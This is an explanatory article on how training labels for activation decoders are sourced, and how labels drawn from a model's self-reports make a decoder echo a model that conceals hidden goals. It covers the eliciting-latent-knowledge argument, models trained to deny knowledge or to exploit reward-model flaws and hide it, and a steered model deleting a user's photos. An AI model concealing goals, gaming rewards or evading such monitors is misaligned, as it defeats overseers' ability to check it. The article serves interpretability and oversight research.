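# Where the training labels come from for decoders that translate a model's activations into language

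## What an activation decoder is and why it lacks an answer key

An activation decoder is a language model that takes the internal state of another language model as input and describes it in words. Researchers build decoders because language models compute with long lists of numbers that people can't read, and the text a model writes only partly reflects what those numbers encode. With a decoder, a researcher can take one of these lists from the middle of a conversation and ask in plain English whether the model has a hidden instruction or is treating the conversation as a test.

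A decoder has to learn to translate activations into language from examples, and each example needs a correct description of an internal state. Nobody can look these descriptions up, so research groups use various substitutes. The choice of substitute largely determines how far a decoder's answers can be trusted.

### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the step at layer ℓ as

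h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the sum of the first two terms. The attention term brings in information from other token positions. The MLP term comes from a small network that works on each position separately and transforms what has arrived there. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. An activation, h, is the value of that total at one layer and one token position.

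A single activation can be worth reading because attention can add information from earlier in the prompt. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024), the paper that named the task of answering open-ended questions about activations, gives the example prompt "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" By the middle layers, attention has had many chances to carry the pirate instruction into the vector at the final question mark, even though that token has nothing to do with pirates.

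Older tools extract some of this information. The logit lens converts h into the tokens the model would output if it stopped at that layer, but a handful of tokens cannot express much. A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property, such as sentiment, from h, and it needs its own labelled examples for every new property. A decoder instead accepts any question that someone can phrase.

### How an activation takes the place of a token

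The decoder usually starts as a copy of the target model, the model whose activations the researcher wants to read. A language model represents every token internally as a vector, so the researcher can give the decoder an activation by reserving a position in the prompt and replacing the vector there with the activation.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a broad mixture of question-answering and text-prediction tasks and gave such decoders the name in their title. They run the target model on some text and store the activations from one layer. Then they write a prompt for the decoder with one placeholder token per stored activation, for instance "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?". As the decoder processes the prompt, they add each stored vector v to the vector x at its placeholder, just after the decoder's second layer:

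x′ = x + ‖x‖ · v / ‖v‖

The fraction keeps the direction of v but discards its length, and multiplying by ‖x‖ gives the result the same length as the vector already in place. This scaling keeps activations from different layers at a size the decoder can handle. The decoder then generates text as any language model does.

Pan and colleagues had overwritten the placeholder instead. They read activations from layer 15 of the target, where they expected the richest meaning, and wrote them into layer 0 of the decoder, so that it had as many layers as possible to process them. Karvonen and colleagues switched to addition after finding that overwriting made activations grow excessively during training. Either method produces a decoder, which *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) formally defines as a probability distribution over answers, given a question and a set of activations.

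### The training triple and its loss

Each training example is a triple (h, q, a): an activation, a question about it, and the answer the decoder should give. The answer a is the label. In the pirate example the target model replies "It be blue, matey". The triple consists of

- h, the activations over "What color is the sky?"
- q, "How will the assistant speak?"
- a, "Like a pirate"

Training minimises the loss

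L = −log p(a | h, q)

where p is the probability that the decoder assigns to the label. A decoder that gives "Like a pirate" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01 the loss is about 4.6. Training changes the decoder's weights to bring the average loss down over many triples. The target model stays as it was.

The loss compares the decoder's text only with the label a. The activation h is just an input, and no term measures whether a is true of h. If the label is wrong, the loss falls just as easily while the decoder learns the wrong answer. In LatentQA, another language model writes the labels from text. The label "like a pirate" describes an instruction and a reply. It is reasonable to guess that it also describes the vectors over the question, but this is uncertain. Pan and colleagues found that the target model did not always follow a plain "Imagine you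 are" instruction, so they had to strengthen the wording.

### Reading activations without training

The first methods of this kind needed no labels because they involved no training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) relies on a model's existing ability to continue a pattern. The method takes an activation from one prompt, such as the one over "CEO", and runs the model on a second prompt, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". Partway through the second run, it replaces the vector at the question mark with the stored activation and lets the computation continue. The pattern leads the model to repeat whatever is in the last position, so the output puts the activation into words. When applied layer by layer to the last token of "Alexander the Great", the method produced first "Great Britain", then "the Great Depression", and finally the king.

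In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) put the activation in a prompt in place of a message and asked the model to repeat or summarise the message. On generated descriptions of a text-game world, SelfIE recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the information about the state of objects, roughly matching a probe trained on 100 examples.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the computation after the swap can add information, so a successful reading does not prove that the vector stored everything in that reading. Chen and colleagues describe the same problem with the reading "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", where the activation may hold only "Mount Everest" and the model supplies the rest by continuing the sentence. To address this, they scored each output word by how much its probability drops when the activation is absent.

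Researchers began training decoders to fix a different weakness. A language model is trained to take word embeddings as input, not layer-15 activations, so the untrained methods often failed. Training the decoder fixes this mismatch. On questions about attributes of a named subject, such as a country's currency, Pan and colleagues' decoder beat Patchscopes by an average of 38.2 percentage points over six tasks. On the currency task, its accuracy was 86.9 per cent, compared with 24.3 per cent for Patchscopes. When the task was to identify which famous person the target model had been told to imitate, the decoder beat SelfIE by more than 75 percentage points.

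These figures show that training makes a decoder far better at taking in the vector, but they are weaker evidence that the decoder reads information in the target model. A decoder that recovers the word "Italy" from an activation can supply the currency, "euro", from its own memory, and *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports strong performance on the commonly used attribute task without access to the target's internals. Accuracy is also not always a reason to prefer a decoder to a probe. Pan and colleagues' decoder beat linear probes by 32.2 points on average, but narrow training in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) produced decoders that consistently matched probes and never significantly exceeded them. A decoder reliably accepts a wider range of questions, but somebody must provide the answers to them.

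### Why every label is a stand-in

Pan and colleagues modelled LatentQA on visual question answering, in which a system answers questions about a photograph. A person can label a photograph by looking at it, but this doesn't work for activations, because nobody can look at h and see "pirate".

The paper acknowledges, among the limitations of its method, that "we have no ground truth for latents" and that the decoder may hallucinate as a result. It offers two reassurances. The first is that a hallucinating decoder could not do well on the paper's reading tests. But those tests score answers against a hidden instruction or a fact about the world, which is the same kind of stand-in that supplied the training labels. The second is that the researchers used the decoder's gradients to change the target model, and its behaviour changed in the intended direction. This is better evidence because it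 involves the target model's behaviour. It supports the claim that the decoder captures the concepts they steered, but it doesn't show that any particular answer about another activation is correct.

A label can even misdescribe an activation while being true of the world. Anthropic's summary of the activation oracle work gives the hypothetical example of a target model that has picked up several clues about a user but hasn't combined them to conclude that the user is Irish. A decoder trained to guess demographics might combine the clues itself and answer "Irish". That answer would match the user's passport but would be wrong about the target model's state, and no document exists that would reveal the error.

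The text the target model was reading serves as a partial answer key, since a decoder's claims about that text can be checked against it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows a decoder asserting that a passage contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it did not. Anyone can catch this confabulation, a specific and confident but false statement, by rereading the passage, but there is no such check for a false statement about the model's reasoning. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes a related problem with released oracles, whose answers were often too vague to falsify and which hallucinated confidently when pushed to be specific.

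### Asking the model instead

A target model can also answer questions about itself, without a second model. If these self-reports were reliable, there would be little need for decoders.

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested models' self-reports on a state that the experimenter controlled. Earlier work had found a direction in the activations of open-weight models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of other bad feelings. Ferrara added that direction to three models' activations while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed, and what. The injection also alters what a model writes, so a model could infer its state from its own odd wording. To control for this, Ferrara also showed the models the altered text without the injection. The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, named pain in none of 2,880 trials with an injection. The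 two smaller models were almost no better at reporting the state with the injection than with the altered text alone.

Yet the information was present at the point where the report begins: a probe there distinguished pain from sadness with a balanced accuracy of 98 to 100 per cent. The state also affected behaviour. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials under the pain direction and 16 to 29 per cent under a sadness direction.

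The "pain" direction may be misnamed. When models completed "I feel:" under it, they wrote "guilty" and "worthless", and no completion under any direction contained a word for physical pain. If "pain" was the wrong answer to expect, the experimenter's label is another stand-in for the right one. But the unmodified Qwen2.5-32B also reported in all 17,640 of its answers that nothing had changed, which is wrong whatever the direction is called.

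Apparent successes also need careful interpretation. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels computed from their own hidden states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well, so the models could have succeeded without consulting their internal states. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites some evidence on the other side from Binder and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour and found signs that it had information its behaviour alone does not reveal. The overview concludes that the overall evidence is mixed and that any ability to introspect is narrow and unreliable.

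Training can also make a model deny what it knows. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to tailor answers to a user's gender and to deny knowing that gender when asked. Barez and colleagues conclude that in cases like this a model's self-report cannot show that it has no hidden objective, and that researchers must check the report against independent evidence.

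### Circularity

Whether a decoder provides that independent evidence depends on where its training labels came from. Suppose a developer asks the target model whether it believed a safety exercise was a test, and it answers no. The developer then gives the model's activations to a decoder, which also answers no. If the decoder's labels came from asking the target model similar questions and recording its replies, the decoder has learned to predict those replies, and its "no" only repeats the model's own answer. This is circularity, which means checking a model's account of itself with a tool whose training answers came from that same account.

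Circular labels may well be true, but agreement between the decoder and the model can't confirm them. The dependence can also be less obvious than in this example, since a label may come from the persona a model displays or the text it writes, even if nobody asked the model about itself. Both are part of the model's self-presentation, meaning how it describes itself or appears in its writing, which may not match its internal state.

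Researchers have used the following sources of labels, together with one method that does without them:

- Instructions: the experimenter orders the target model to adopt a persona or a goal and takes the answer from the order.
- Surrounding text: the answer is the words just before or after the activation's position, or some property of the text, such as its sentiment.
- The target model's own outputs: the answer comes from what the model goes on to write, including what it writes about itself.
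- Planted facts: experimenters train a secret or a habit into the model, so that they know what a correct answer would be.
- Interventions and other interpretability tools: researchers change an activation or an input and record the effect on the output, or they borrow a description from another method of analysis.
- Reconstruction: a second model rebuilds the activation from the decoder's description, and the closeness of the match takes the place of a label, an approach that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, adopted because labelled training works only where researchers can somehow obtain the truth about an activation.

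## How to trace a label to its origin

The categories in that list are too coarse to show which labels are circular. A label taken from the target model's own outputs might be the next word of a recipe, or the model's answer when someone asks whether it has a hidden goal. Anyone who wants to know whether a decoder can contradict its target has to look at how the individual answers in the training set came about. Three questions settle most cases:

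- Who or what fixed the label? It could be an experimenter's instruction, a web page, a measured change in behaviour or the target model.
- Do the target model's own words lie on the path from that source to the label?
- Could the label ever contradict what the target model says about itself?

In the pirate example, the label comes from the experimenter's instruction. It stays "like a pirate" even if the target model later replies that it has no special instructions, so the label can contradict the model's reply. If the experimenter had instead asked the model about its instructions and used the reply as the label, no such contradiction would be possible.

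Many labels fall between these extremes. *Building Better Activation Oracles* builds training data from the target model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, split the reasoning in two and wrote a question about the later part that could not easily be answered from the text of the earlier part. The answer still comes from the target model's words, although nobody asked the model about itself. If the model admits something in its written reasoning and denies it elsewhere, such a label can contradict the denial, but it can't reveal a consideration that the model left out of its written reasoning.

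It also matters when the label was produced. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model asked afterwards whether a transcript came from an evaluation can combine clues it had not combined while writing. Even a sincere answer could therefore misdescribe the earlier activation.

### Four strategies a decoder can learn

Training adjusts a decoder until its answers match the labels, and quite different ways of answering can achieve that. Suppose a target model has learned that a fictional woman called Alice comes from Peru, and has also learned to say that it knows nothing about her. A researcher collects activations while the model reads "Alice went to the market", and asks a decoder where Alice comes from. If the activations encode the link to Peru, the answer depends on the decoder's strategy:

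- Reading the state: the decoder extracts the link and answers "Peru".
- Text inversion: the decoder recovers the sentence about the market and reasons from that. It can do no better than a person who reads the prompt.
- Predicting the self-presentation: the decoder answers "the model doesn't know", because the target model would say so.
- Answering from prior knowledge: the decoder answers "England", because many of the Alices in its own training data were English.

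These answers differ only because the example is contrived. If the sentence were "Alice flew home to Peru" and the model talked openly about her, a decoder could answer correctly by reading the model's state, reconstructing the input text or predicting what the model would say. A decoder can also combine strategies, for example by recovering "Italy" from an activation and supplying "euro" from memory.

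*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* borrows the term "privileged" from philosophy to describe the information a decoder should add. In philosophy, knowledge about an agent's state is privileged when others can't observe it directly. For a language model, privileged information is what someone can get by inspecting its internal states but not through black-box access, such as prompting. A decoder's answer of "Peru" is privileged if the model hides it and the prompt doesn't mention it. If the prompt mentions it, the answer is correct but not privileged, because the researcher could have read it in the transcript.

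The origin of a label determines which shortcut a decoder can use to predict it. When the answer is in the surrounding text, text inversion (reconstructing that text from the activations) is enough. When the answer is a common fact about the world, prior knowledge is often enough. When the answer is the model's self-report, the labels train the decoder to predict how the model describes itself, so doing that is the task rather than a shortcut.

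### A worked example

Take 1,000 pairs of an activation and a yes-or-no answer to the question "Is the model pursuing a hidden goal?" In 990 pairs, the true state and the self-presentation agree. In the other ten, the model has a hidden goal and presents itself as having none. One decoder reads the state perfectly, and another reads only the self-presentation. Their scores depend on what the labels record:

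| Labels | Decoder that reads the state | Decoder that reads only self-presentation |
|---|---|---|
| True state, with 10 disagreements | 100% | 99% |
| Self-reports, with 10 disagreements | 99% | 100% |
| Planted true state, with 500 disagreements | 100% | 50% |

With self-reports as labels, the accurate decoder is marked wrong on the only ten pairs where a decoder would be useful. The one-point gap also understates the effect on training. Suppose each decoder gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.99. The loss is then about 0.01 when that answer matches the label and about 4.6 when it doesn't. The average loss over the 1,000 pairs is about 0.056 for the accurate decoder and about 0.010 for the other, so training pushes the decoder towards repeating the self-report.

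A developer who distrusts the ten disputed pairs might delete them. Both decoders then score 100 per cent on the remaining 990, so the labels no longer favour the wrong decoder, but the developer has also lost the only evidence that could favour the right one.

Planted states help because the experimenter can make models' self-presentation often disagree with their actual states. With 500 disagreements, a decoder that reads only the self-presentation does no better than chance. But the experimenter has to vary the form the disagreement takes. If every model with a planted goal denies it in the same phrase, a decoder can learn to answer "yes" whenever that phrase appears and score 100 per cent without reading anything else.

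### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made an earlier form of this argument in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, three years before LatentQA. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors. One part, the predictor, takes camera footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans would let a thief tamper with the camera and take the diamond. The predicted video would then show a diamond on its pedestal, although the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere to predict the video correctly.

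To extract this knowledge, the developers train a reporter, an extra component that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People supply the labels, but only for scenes simple enough to understand fully. The trained reporter could be a direct translator, which finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and describes it in human terms, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe.

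If the labels contain no mistakes, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training and have the same loss. Their answers differ only when the camera shows something false, and then the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If people mislabel some training scenes, the human simulator can reproduce their mistakes and reach a lower loss than the direct translator.

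An activation decoder is a reporter in this sense. Its labels often come from a person or another model reading text, so the text takes the place of the video. A decoder that recovers the text and answers as the labeller would corresponds to the human simulator. If the text includes the target model's account of itself and the labeller accepts it, this decoder repeats that account.

Christiano and colleagues looked for a fix by proposing training methods and searching for a counterexample to each. In one proposal, which resembles planting facts, a trusted person operates the building, tries to fool the other people watching, and then supplies the labels. This operator might exploit one of a hundred software flaws, while an observer thinks of three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer would then give answers that don't match the operator's labels. But a reporter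 that checked for all hundred flaws would match the labels and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. Planted facts have a similar limit, since they test a decoder only on the kinds of secret that experimenters thought to plant.

Other proposals keep the same labels and add a penalty meant to favour the direct translator. A penalty on complexity looks promising because a human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, whereas a translator only has to locate each concept in the predictor. However, translation may become more complicated as the predictor grows, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Another option is to penalise inconsistent answers, such as when a reporter describes tampering in one scene but not in a nearly identical one where the tampering is harder to see. A more sophisticated simulator could keep its answers consistent,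 although "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls its own argument for this far from watertight.

### Replies to the argument

The Alignment Research Center, which produced the report, ran a contest for better ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, mostly for ideas that the known counterexamples didn't rule out and that required new counterexamples.

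One popular group of proposals anticipated training by reconstruction. A second model reconstructs the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and the reporter earns a reward when the reconstruction is accurate. The Alignment Research Center objected that the reporter could encode information in its choice of wording, or in arbitrary answers to questions that no person can check. The second model would learn the code, so false answers could still help it reconstruct the activations.

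Another group of proposals restricts how much of the predictor the reporter can use, in the hope that a human simulator would need more of it than a direct translator would. Decoders that read a single activation have this restriction built in. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that their decoder is less able to draw extra inferences because it never receives the full context. In the contest's counterexample, a reporter may need fewer activations to work out what a person will believe than to work out the truth.

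Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument into theorems. They replace the human with any evaluator that rewards an answer when it matches the evaluator's own best guess, and call a system that learns to predict those guesses an evaluation simulator. They prove two results about it:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the pattern of mistakes is learnable, every system that performs optimally under all conditions is an evaluation simulator.
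- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, unless something besides the score favours an honest system.

The first result applies to self-report labels from a model that conceals its goals. These labels are wrong whenever the model conceals something, and a capable decoder can learn that simple rule. The second result applies to careful labels on easy cases.

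The theorems are about ideal systems, and the second result shows only that a bad outcome is possible, not how likely it is. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which may not hold for a neural network. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, because translating what the predictor already represents may be the most natural solution, but they were looking for a method that works in the worst case. Their argument gives a reason to doubt that good scores on the training labels show what a decoder is reading, but it doesn't show that any existing decoder is a simulator.

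*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates the contrast between translator and simulator and suggests a way around the problem. The developer trains the model with evaluators of varying reliability and tells it how reliable each one is. After training, the developer asks for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. For a decoder, this might mean marking every training example with the origin of its label. The developer would still be relying on the decoder to extrapolate to better labels than any it was trained on.

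### A decoder copied from the target model

The target model's self-presentation can also influence a decoder that starts as a copy of the target, because the copy inherits whatever produces the target's descriptions of itself. If developers trained the target to deny having a goal, the copy starts with the same tendency and may answer "no" because of it, whatever the activation encodes.

A decoder that starts as a copy of the target model may also repeat what the target learned in training without reading it from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the models that score answers during training. Other training had taught it to exploit those flaws and conceal that it did so. The decoder started as a copy of this model, and its explanations sometimes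 named the Oxford study, although its own later training data never mentioned it. They acknowledge that the decoder's initial weights carried implicit knowledge of the documents, so the study's name could have come from the activation, the decoder's weights or both. A decoder for a later layer did not bring up reward models in this way, which is some evidence that the activation mattered, though the two decoders were also trained separately.

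Christiano and colleagues considered a similar shortcut, in which the reporter reuses the predictor's existing knowledge of how people behave. They decided not to focus on it because a reporter could also learn to simulate people from scratch. Similarly, a decoder built from an unrelated model doesn't start out able to imitate the target, but it will learn to if its labels are self-reports.

It is unclear how much performance a developer loses by using an unrelated model as the decoder. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, a decoder built from Llama 3 named countries' currencies from Llama 3's activations with 79 per cent accuracy, while one built from Ministral and trained on the same model's activations scored zero. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that a decoder built from the smaller Qwen3-4B slightly outperformed a Llama-3.1-8B model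 reading its own activations. But the Qwen decoder had learned only to reconstruct the source text, so its success shows that an unrelated model can be good at text inversion, not that it can read privileged information.

Training on a target's activations can teach a decoder not to report what the target hides, even if the decoder's initial weights come from a clean model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* used target models that knew a secret word and gave hints without saying it. The oracles started as copies of the base model the targets shared, which had no secret. An oracle trained on the base model's activations named the secret word in 94 per cent of cases, but oracles trained on activations from a model hiding that same word named it in only 35 per cent.

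### Labels written by another language model

The target model's claims about itself can also enter the labels unnoticed through the labeller. OpenAI's o1 wrote the LatentQA labels, and Sonnet 4.6 wrote the newer ones about chains of thought. Labels written by a separate model aren't necessarily independent of the target, because the labeller had only text to go on. If the target writes that its only aim is to help, a labeller that takes this at face value will record that as its only aim. The origin test therefore has to trace each label back to the text the labeller read.

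Labels also pick up the labeller's habits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained their decoders on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, and the summaries' style of short paragraphs with bold headings persisted through all later training. A labeller's account of itself could enter the labels too, though these summaries probably contained little of it because they described ordinary text. That risk would be greater if the labeller described conversations with a model from its own family, since both may have learned the same account of what such models are like.

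*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much of a labeller's influence remains after later training. The experimenters asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into its descriptions of text. They first trained a decoder for Qwen2.5-7B on these descriptions, then trained it by reconstruction. After 200 steps of reconstruction training, only 0.6 per cent of its explanations mentioned Carthage. False descriptions lasted much longer. When Claude's starting descriptions were deliberately false, 99.3 per cent of the finished decoder's statements were still implausible. Even so, the rebuilt activations accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in the originals, compared with 70 per cent after a normal start.

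The result comes from a single small model with limited training data, and even the normally started decoder made plausible statements only 7.6 per cent of the time, but the contrast is still informative. Praise of Carthage took up space without helping to rebuild the activation, whereas a false description can help if it varies with the text. So a labeller's mistaken belief about the target model could also persist if it varied between conversations.

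### Independence and correctness

The origin test shows whether a label depends on the target model's self-presentation. It doesn't show whether the label is right. Friedl and colleagues give two definitions that help to keep these apart. An answer y about a variable Y is truthful if Y = y in the world. It is honest if y is the most probable value according to the system's own model of the world, given what the system observes:

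P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = y′ | observations) for every alternative y′

A decoder should report the target model's best guess, even when that guess is mistaken. The label "Irish", taken from a user's passport, would be independent of the model and true of the user, but it would be the wrong label if the model had not concluded that the user was Irish. In the worked example, by contrast, 99 per cent of the self-reports were correct even though they were circular.

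Independent labels, which don't rely on the target model's self-reports, can also contain mistakes that a decoder learns. If the target model doesn't follow its assigned persona whenever a user asks about medicine, a label copied from the persona instruction will be wrong in every medical conversation. A decoder can fit those labels perfectly by recovering the instruction from the activation, but it will then misreport the model's state.

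Random labelling mistakes do less harm than mistakes caused by the model's concealment. In the example of 1,000 pairs with ten disagreements, suppose an independent source gets 20 labels wrong at random. The decoder that reads the state matches 98 per cent of the labels and the decoder that reads only the self-presentation matches about 97 per cent, so the better decoder still scores higher. If the source instead makes only six mistakes, all in pairs where the model's concealment fooled the labeller, the labels are more accurate but favour the worse decoder. The decoder that reads the state then scores 99.4 per cent, and the one that reads only the self-presentation scores 99.6.

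## Labels from system prompts and assigned personas

An experimenter can give the target model an instruction and take the label from that instruction, without consulting the model. Pan and colleagues built the LatentQA dataset this way. Karvonen and colleagues included it in the training mixture for activation oracles, and according to *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to teach their reconstruction-trained decoder to answer questions. Any fault in these labels may therefore have passed into several later decoders.

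### How the LatentQA dataset is built

Most prompts give a labeller little to describe. A model asked "What color is the sky?" answers in its usual style, and a question about its persona has no interesting answer. Pan and colleagues therefore put a control prompt in front, which is an instruction that gives the target model a known persona, goal or piece of information. They call the ordinary request that follows it the stimulus. The pirate example comes about in five steps:

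1. An early version of OpenAI's o1 writes a control, "Be a pirate".
2. o1 expands the control into a dialogue by adding a stimulus, "What color is the sky?", and a reply, "It be blue, matey".
3. o1 writes questions and answers about the dialogue. Some ask for the control itself, such as "How will the assistant speak?" with the answer "Like a pirate". Others ask what follows from the control, such as "What is the model's goal?" with the answer "To sail the Seven Seas".
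4. The researchers run the target model on the text and record its activations.
5. They train the decoder to produce each answer from the activations and the question.

The finished dataset has 16,732 items. Of these, 4,670 give the model a goal, such as using alliteration in its next sentence, and 3,359 give it a persona. The remaining 8,703, just over half, are extractive, meaning that the control supplies some information and the question is about that information. For example, a pirate-themed control might mention that the ship carries rum, followed by a question about the cargo. For an extractive label to be correct, the target model only has to have taken in the text, but for a persona label it also has to act on it.

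"Be a pirate" doesn't mention sailing, so o1 supplied the goal in the Seven Seas answer from the popular image of pirates. The target model was answering a question about the sky, and its activations may have held nothing about a voyage. A decoder can match the label with the word "pirate" and some general knowledge. Pan and colleagues call the dataset "pseudo-labeled" in the abstract in the conference listing, and the term fits such answers.

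### Masking the control

Because the residual stream starts from each token's own vector, the activations over "Be a pirate" contain the word "pirate" in an easily copied form. In early experiments, Pan and colleagues found that decoders trained on a naively built dataset often failed to generalise, and they adopted three design decisions that helped. The most important one here is masking, which means that in some examples they withhold the activations over the control and give the decoder only those over the stimulus.

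Masking works because of the direction in which information flows. These models attend only to earlier positions, so the activation at position t of the stimulus is

h_t = F(c, s_1, ..., s_t)

where c is the control and s_1 to s_t are the stimulus tokens so far. The question never mentions pirates, so anything about them in h_t must have come from c.

Another of the three decisions was to mix examples that draw on different parts of the dialogue:

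| Activations given to the decoder | Text in the pirate example | Where the decoder can find "pirate" |
|---|---|---|
| Control | "Be a pirate" | In the words themselves |
| Stimulus | "What color is the sky?" | Only in what attention brought from the control |
| Stimulus and completion | "What color is the sky?" and "It be blue, matey" | In what attention brought, and in the style of the reply |

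The stimulus examples are the only ones in which the words at the recorded positions don't reveal the answer. In the others, a decoder can learn to reconstruct those words and infer the answer from them.

Even the stimulus examples allow a subtler form of text inversion. Attention can carry the word "pirate" into later activations even when the target model is about to ignore its instruction and answer in its usual voice. A decoder that recovers the instruction from those activations will still match the label, so masking prevents direct copying, but the decoder may still be reading the prompt indirectly.

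### Whether the target takes up the role

The remaining design decision is how to handle target models that ignore their instructions. Pan and colleagues used two remedies. The first was a more insistent control, which tells the model to base its answers on the instructions and to show as many of the persona's properties as possible. The second, which they considered more robust, was to have a more capable model write the control, the stimulus and the completion. For example, if o1 writes the completion "It be blue, matey", the dialogue is certain to contain a pirate's reply.

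However, o1 wrote those words, so the decoder learns what the target model's activations look like while the target processes a pirate's speech. A model reading a pirate's lines in a novel would also have to represent them as pirate speech. These activations may resemble those of a target that is producing such speech itself, but the dataset doesn't establish this.

The scripted reply cannot correct the labels for the stimulus examples, because it comes after the question and h_t depends only on tokens up to position t. A better reply makes the label agree with the dialogue, but it does not change the activations over "What color is the sky?" If the target would have answered in its default voice, the label is still wrong.

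The prompts in the appendix of Pan and colleagues' paper also have o1 write the target model's acceptance of its role. An acceptance placed before the question can affect the activations over the question, because a language model tends to continue a conversation the way it began. The target is then more likely to be playing its assigned persona, such as a pirate, when the researchers record its activations. But the context now contains a self-description in the model's voice, which a decoder can also learn to use.

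### The hidden-persona test

Pan and colleagues tested whether their decoder could identify a persona that was not in its training data. They told the target model "Pretend you are X", where X was a famous person or a fictional character, and had it respond to the same five everyday requests for every persona. The decoder received only the activations from the user's side of the conversation. They asked it for the assistant's persona on an easy list of 25 fictional characters, scientists and politicians, and for the assistant's most famous discovery on a hard list of 25 scientists. GPT-4 then used the decoder's answers to choose the most likely name from the list. If it chose wrong, it received the decoder's answer for another dialogue and chose again.

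With an 8B target model, meaning one with about eight billion adjustable weights, Pan and colleagues report 100 per cent accuracy on the easy list and 92 per cent on the hard one. With a 1B model, the figures fall to 30 and 12 per cent. The cause of the drop is hard to identify because the decoder shrinks along with its target. The smaller target may represent its persona less clearly, and the smaller decoder may be worse at interpreting that representation or may lack information about what the scientist discovered. The retries also make the low scores harder to interpret. One random guess from 25 names is right 4 per cent of the time, but five different random guesses would succeed 20 per cent of the time, so 12 per cent may be no better than chance.

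For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4 the whole dialogue, including the assistant's replies but not the instruction, and asked it to name the persona. The decoder beat GPT-4 by 2.7 percentage points on the easy list and 18.7 on the hard one. In one case, the target was playing Claude Shannon and hinted that it was a codebreaker. The hint fitted Alan Turing equally well, so GPT-4 could not tell the two apart, but the decoder gave details that pointed to Shannon.

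This is good evidence that activations over the user's words carry information about the instruction and that a trained decoder can extract it for new personas. It is weaker evidence of privileged information, because the system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a conversation) named the persona, as in "Pretend you are Claude Shannon". GPT-4 did not see that prompt, while the decoder read activations that the prompt had shaped. Anyone who can record a model's activations can usually read its system prompt too.

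### Decoders for beliefs about the user

A system prompt can also give the target model a belief about the person it is talking to. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Transluce made labels from such prompts. They checked that the target acted on each belief before keeping the label.

Their dataset, SynthSys, covers 80 attributes of a user, such as gender, marital status and how often the user exercises. One system prompt reads "You're conversing with someone who fits in exercise a few times each month", and the user then asks how many calories to eat per day. The target model writes two replies. GPT-4.1-mini reads each reply together with the user's question, but without the system prompt, and answers multiple-choice questions about which value of the attribute the assistant seems to assume. The average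 of its probabilities is what Choi and colleagues call the model's revealed belief. They keep an example only if the intended value a is the most probable one and

p(a) > p₀(a) + 0.01

where p₀(a) is the probability of the same value when the system prompt is empty. The comparison matters because models have defaults. A model that takes every user for an American would otherwise pass the check for "American" without having used the prompt.

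For Llama-3.1-8B, 78,964 of 399,232 candidate examples (about 20 per cent) passed the filter, and for the 70B model 26 per cent did. Many of the rejected labels looked plausible but had no support in the target's behaviour, and the LatentQA procedure has no comparable filter. The pass rates don't measure how often a model follows its system prompt, because the filter also removes questions on which the attribute has little bearing. When Choi and colleagues trained decoders on unfiltered data, the decoders read user attributes about as well as those trained on filtered data, or worse, and often deteriorated as training went on. Part of that difference may be due to the poor questions rather than the false labels.

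The decoder receives activations only from the user's message, which again prevents it from copying the system prompt. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) gives an example of what these activations can contain. Its encoder compresses activations into a short list of active concepts, each with an automatically written description. In one example, the system message contained "user = woman" and the user asked about brain fog. The concepts active over the user's message included one for words such as "her", "girl" and "she", although the message contained none of those words.

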